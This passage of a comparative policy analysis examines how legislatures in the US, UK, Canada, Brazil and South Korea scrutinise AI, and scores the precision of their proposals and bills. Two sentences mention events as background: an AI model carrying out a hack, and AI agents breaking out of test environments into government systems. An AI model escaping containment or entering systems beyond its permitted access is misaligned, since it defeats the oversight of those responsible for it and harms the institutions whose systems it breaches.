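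Five cases picked for their outcomes can't show that any of these features causes a bill to pass. Classifying or dating a few of them differently could change the pattern. A critic might call recombinant DNA a broad subject, for example, because the rules would have covered universities, drug companies and farm research. The GENIUS Act took almost twelve years if counted from the first hearing described here, but only five months from its introduction. The table also omits the many technologies that get a hearing or two but no law. A proper test would start with a random sample of technologies and trace what happened to each.

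### Whether AI is unusual

By these comparisons, AI hearings have had fairly typical results. Like the nanotechnology act, the AI research laws of 2020 and 2021 coordinated federal research and came partly from the leaders of the House Science Committee. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, like the children's privacy law, requires websites to deal with one well-defined harm. Attempts to write general rules for AI developers have gone much like those on consumer privacy, with detailed bills, repeated hearings and a dispute over state laws. Ten years without a general AI law isn't unusual either, given how long stablecoin legislation took.

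The cases also don't suggest that Congress has lost an earlier ability to legislate on new technologies. It failed to regulate recombinant DNA while it still had the Office of Technology Assessment, and it passed the other three laws after closing the office. The long decline in hearings that examine solutions may have made committees worse at their work, but it didn't prevent Congress from passing the children's privacy law or the nanotechnology act.

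A bigger difference with AI is that Congress can rely less on funding to influence developers. NIH's guidelines had force because scientists feared losing their grants, whereas the leading AI companies pay for most of their own work. The government has some similar influence as a customer, and Matheny proposed using it by putting security and screening terms in federal contracts, but a company that doesn't need a contract can turn it down.

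Within about five years of issuing its first guidelines, NIH had exempted much of the research it once restricted, because experiments suggested the work was less dangerous than feared. Delay therefore did little harm. Warnings about AI, by contrast, have grown more serious during the years of hearings, and by 2026 members of Congress were responding to an actual hack by an AI model.

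## AI inquiries in the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and South Korea

A US congressional committee doesn't have to publish conclusions after a hearing, and the executive branch doesn't have to respond to any it publishes. In the United Kingdom, a committee normally ends an inquiry with a written report, and the government replies to its recommendations. In Canada, Brazil and South Korea, committees had draft AI laws to examine. Many US hearings on AI had no report, government reply or bill, so these four countries offer a rough test of whether any of the three would have helped.

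| Country | Who wrote the AI text | What the committee produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nobody: the inquiries had no bill | A report with recommendations | The government replies, by convention within two months |
| Canada | The government | An amended bill | The full House votes, then the Senate |
| Brazil | A commission of jurists | An amended bill | Both chambers vote |
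| South Korea | Members of both main parties | One bill merged from many | The single chamber votes |

The United Kingdom and Canada have parliamentary systems, where ministers sit in the legislature. The government introduces most of the bills that become law and controls much of the timetable, so a committee that wants a new law mainly has to persuade ministers. Brazil and South Korea, like the United States, elect a president separately from the legislature, and their legislators introduced the main Brazilian and South Korean AI bills.

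### AI in parliamentary speeches

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined how legislators talk about AI and work. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample includes the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil but not South Korea. They used a word search to find speeches that might concern AI, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 about its effects on work and sort the responses that speakers favored.

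Promoting and investing in AI made up 55 percent of those responses, regulation and restriction 22 percent, training 21 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out 2 percent. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favor promotion, even after adjusting for ideology, country and year. In Britain and Canada, the party that decides which bills the government introduces is therefore also the one more likely to favor promoting AI.

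The study covers speeches in the main chamber, not committee hearings, and it deals with work rather than safety. It doesn't measure how specific proposals are, so a vague call for investment counts the same as a detailed spending plan. But it suggests that the requests for research money at early US hearings were part of a wider pattern, in which politicians find it easier to support AI than to restrict it.

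### How British select committees work

Each select committee in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, covers a government department or theme. Its members choose a subject, invite written evidence and question witnesses over several months. Select committees don't usually amend bills, which go to separate committees. The members who know the evidence best may therefore have no part in amending a bill that results from it.

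An inquiry gives members more chances to follow up than a single hearing does. *Oral evidence* (2023) is the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's session on AI governance on December 13, 2023. Its questions are numbered 756 to 822 because the numbering continues through the whole inquiry. Eight members attended, and the witnesses were Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for technology, and the top civil servant in her department. Unlike most witnesses at the US hearings, Donelan could have proposed legislation on the government's behalf.

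In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, Benton and Russell (2013) tracked how governments responded to the recommendations of seven British House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40 percent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant policy changes also succeeded.

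That is a much better record than AI bills have in Congress, but the two aren't comparable, because a recommendation may ask only for a review or a change in guidance, which a minister can order without a vote. A committee can also raise its success rate by asking for less. But the figures leave out some of a committee's influence. Benton and Russell's interviews suggested that officials sometimes change a policy because they expect a committee to question them about it.

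### Three British inquiries, 2016 to 2024

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, eight months before Cruz's first hearing in the US Senate. It published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), on October 12. The report recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the technology, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016) explains. The committee wanted to base the commission at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The institute wrote to the committee about the idea within nine days, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016).

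The government replied in January 2017 but didn't create the commission. The leaders of two national academies' joint project on data governance still welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the right principles and regulation (Royal Society, 2017).

The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, set up its own temporary committee on AI in 2017. Its April 2018 report recommended that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, draw up an ethical code for public and private organizations that develop or adopt AI. WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes the government's June reply as broadly supportive. Ministers used much of the reply to describe what they were already doing, including setting up the Centre, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council.

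The Lords debated the report in November. The minister who replied said that the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, had given the government "a mixed scorecard" but called its work a good start, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The government had by then announced who would chair the AI Council, so the minister could report some progress. No one was obliged to give a similar account in response to the US Senate roadmap or the House task force report.

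The third inquiry ended on May 28, 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The committee said the government should "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation", according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Labour won an election five weeks later. The King's Speech, which the monarch reads to Parliament, sets out the laws a government plans to pass. In the July speech, the new government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, according to Edwards and Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

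The government replied to the committee in January 2025. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

The table scores one recommendation from each inquiry. As with the US reports, a recommendation doesn't get the actor point just for asking the government or legislature to legislate.

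| Inquiry | Recommendation | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 2016 | A standing commission should develop principles for AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lords, 2018 | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should write an ethical code for organizations that develop or adopt AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Commons, 2024 | The government should stand ready to introduce AI-specific legislation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

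Ministers agreed most clearly with the vaguest of the three recommendations, which they could accept without deciding which companies a law would cover or what those companies would have to do. A government can therefore agree with a committee and still leave the hard choices for later. These are single recommendations from long reports, and the 2024 committee also made more specific ones, so the scores don't show that the inquiries became vaguer.

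All three replies missed the two-month convention, taking about 14, 10 and 32 weeks. The election accounts for part of the last delay.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has a more demanding procedure. The government answers its recommendations one by one, usually with a target date for those it accepts. The committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) page lists a report in March 2025, government replies in July and September, and a further letter in November from the technology department's top official about the recommendations. This follow-up suits recommendations about the government's own use of AI, because the official who has to reply can also carry them out.

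### The United Kingdom in December 2026

The UK's promised law on powerful AI models has not appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026 didn't mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties that increase with risk. The government's reply on November 20 emphasized the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

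Two days before that reply, another Commons committee made much fuller demands. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to halt a model's deployment. US senators had heard proposals on all three in 2023. The committee also wants the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together, including a possible duty on developers to prevent harm.

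Britain already has a body that can test advanced models, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. But the institute isn't a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation from companies. The committee points out that a company doesn't have to give the institute a model before release, or act if the institute thinks the model is more dangerous than the company does.

Ministers had rejected part of this program before their formal reply was due. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on December 6 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that companies would respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain. Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.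 Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, countered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

Reynolds has a point, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and could survive without British customers. His objection is strongest against rules that would delay a release. A duty to report serious incidents would burden a company much less, so there is less reason to think it would make a company leave the market.

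The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international agreement first. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, that he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with the other G20 countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims, which include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. The G20 summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham gave no date for a British AI bill.

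The government is nevertheless using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to introduce some AI rules. In October it said it would consider using the bill and the rules made under it to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later it proposed an amendment but left much of the detail to later regulations and a consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies were based.

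These powers are hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law. In ten years of inquiries, committees have published three major reports on AI and several smaller ones, yet Britain's first binding rules for AI developers may come from a late amendment to a bill about cyberattacks. Burnham acknowledged to the Liaison Committee that the bill didn't deal with all the problems AI raised.

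### Canada: a bill that died in committee

Canada's government began with a bill, C-27, which it introduced in June 2022. The bill combined two privacy measures with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results. The most serious offenses would have carried fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

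But the bill left the government to define a high-impact system later by regulation, so members of Parliament couldn't tell whether they were voting on rules for hiring software, chatbots or both. The main duty scores 3 because it has an actor, an action and a penalty but no settled scope.

The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023, and hearings began that September. The first witness, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee that the government would propose amendments. Members objected that later witnesses would be commenting on a text the government was about to change. Champagne sent an outline in October and the full wording of the AI amendments at the end of November, after the committee had heard from many witnesses.

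The table compares the original bill with the changes Champagne proposed.

| Issue | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Left to regulations | Seven classes, including systems for hiring, health care and policing |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No separate rules | Duties to assess risks, test safeguards and report serious incidents |
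| Oversight | A commissioner inside the minister's own department | More powers for the commissioner, still inside the department |

The list of classes raises the main duty's score to 4. Critics inside and outside Parliament had complained about the missing definition since 2022, so the amendments are good evidence that scrutiny can make a rule more concrete. They are weaker evidence that the hearings did so, because Champagne had promised changes before anyone else testified.

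Oversight was harder to fix by amendment. Several witnesses argued that a department responsible for promoting the AI industry shouldn't also regulate it, and wanted an independent regulator. Others thought the government had consulted too few people outside industry and should withdraw the AI part of the bill and start again. In early 2024, Yoshua Bengio urged the committee to pass a law quickly even though the bill was imperfect.

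The committee began to amend the bill in April 2024, starting with the privacy sections. Members stalled on a proposed tribunal to hear privacy appeals and never reached the AI part. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and ended the parliamentary session, which killed every government bill still in progress in the House. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he wouldn't simply bring back the old act.

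Witnesses in Canada discussed definitions, penalties and the regulator's independence, much as US witnesses became more specific when they had a document to discuss. But they couldn't make the committee finish its work. A separate AI bill might have reached a vote sooner, though the Liberals had no majority of their own in the House, and the same disputes over consultation and independence could have delayed a shorter bill too.

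### Brazil: a bill written by jurists

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill in September 2021 that consisted largely of principles. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco thought the subject needed more work, and in early 2022 he appointed a commission of 18 jurists to prepare a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was responsible for its report.

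The commission heard more than 50 specialists at public hearings that spring, in twelve panels on separate subjects. It also received about a hundred written submissions. Its job was to draft a law, so it had to turn this evidence into articles and definitions. In December 2022 it delivered a report of more than 900 pages with a draft bill, which Pacheco introduced in May 2023 as Bill 2338.

The jurists proposed different rules for different levels of risk. Their draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect people. It also gave people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and the right to contest them. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $10 million) or 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil for each violation.

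The assessment rule barely scores 4. The draft relied on a "competent authority" to enforce the law but left the president to choose which one, because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose new executive agencies. The commission of jurists therefore couldn't settle every element of the law, even though it had months to work and didn't need to win votes.

A temporary Senate committee then held more hearings and published several revised versions of the bill. It proposed that the national data protection authority coordinate enforcement, which filled the gap. Under pressure from technology companies and opposition senators, it also removed social media platforms' content selection algorithms from the high-risk list. The full Senate approved the bill on December 10, 2024.

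The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee began work in May 2025 and held another round of hearings. The Chamber had not voted by the end of that year. If the deputies amend the text, it must return to the Senate. Brazil's AI bill is the most carefully prepared of the four countries', but it is not yet clear that such preparation gets a bill through a second chamber.

### South Korea: nineteen bills merged into one

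South Korea's National Assembly requires a committee to hold a public hearing on any bill that would create an entirely new law, unless the committee votes to skip it. Its science and technology committee had already tried to write an AI law during the Assembly's previous term. In February 2023, a subcommittee approved a text that would have let companies introduce AI products first and face regulation afterward. Human rights groups attacked that principle, and the bill expired with the term in May 2024.

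Members of the new Assembly quickly introduced their own AI bills. The committee held its public hearing in September 2024 and merged 19 bills into one text, which it approved in November. The members' bills had much in common, including support for the industry and extra duties for the riskiest systems, so the committee could concentrate on their differences. The merged text omitted a list of banned uses that some members and civil society groups wanted.

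The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favor. This was three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and twelve days after the Assembly impeached him. Both main parties evidently wanted the act enough to pass it during a constitutional crisis. It came into force on January 22, 2026.

The act requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI. The science ministry can fine companies that don't up to 30 million won (about $20,000). This rule scores 4. The act also requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks throughout a model's life, but it left the size threshold to a government decree. The decree set it at 10²⁶ operations, the figure Matheny had used as an example in Congress. The safety duty therefore scores 3 in the act alone and 4 with the decree.

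Canada's bill had a similar gap, which was one of the main objections to it. South Korean legislators accepted the gap in theirs, perhaps because much less was at stake for companies. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the Canadian one, and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year. Civil society groups complained that the act banned nothing and did little for people harmed by AI. A weak law is easier to pass, so the committee's procedure doesn't fully explain why the act passed.

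### Whether reports, replies or draft laws help

The next table compares the four cases. The scores are for each case's most complete rule or recommendation scored above, after any amendments or decree.

| Country | Bill before the committee | Formal government reply | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | 3 | No AI law by December 2026 |
| Canada | Yes | No | 4 | Bill died, January 2025 |
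| Brazil | Yes | No | 4 | Senate passed it, December 2024; no Chamber vote by the end of 2025 |
| South Korea | Yes | No | 4 | Law in force since January 2026 |

A duty to report has the weakest effect on precision. British committees always had to write down their conclusions, but these could be as vague as saying that the government should stand ready to act. The recommendations from the three inquiries score no better than those in the US Senate roadmap and House task force report, which were not produced under such a duty. *Guardrails for growth* covers enforcement much more thoroughly, but it came after AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, so those events may explain the change better than procedure does.

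A government reply mainly improves accountability. The January 2025 reply makes it easier to show that British ministers agreed to legislate and then put it off. In the United States, a witness's proposal can be ignored without anyone having to reject it. Congress could copy part of the British practice by asking agencies to answer a committee's recommendations by a set date, but agencies can't promise legislation, which only Congress can pass.

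A draft law does the most to make proposals precise, since all three countries that had one ended up with rules that scored 4. This is partly circular, because a bill, unlike a report, has to name duties and penalties. Better evidence comes from Canada and Brazil, where having a text let people see what was missing. Canada's amendments added a scope, and Brazil's senators added an enforcer.

South Korea, Canada and Brazil all had a bill to consider, but only South Korea's became law. South Korea has a single legislative chamber, and both main parties wanted a law. Canada's committee had to deal with privacy and AI in one bill and ran out of time. Brazil's bill, like many in the United States, still needed approval from a second chamber.
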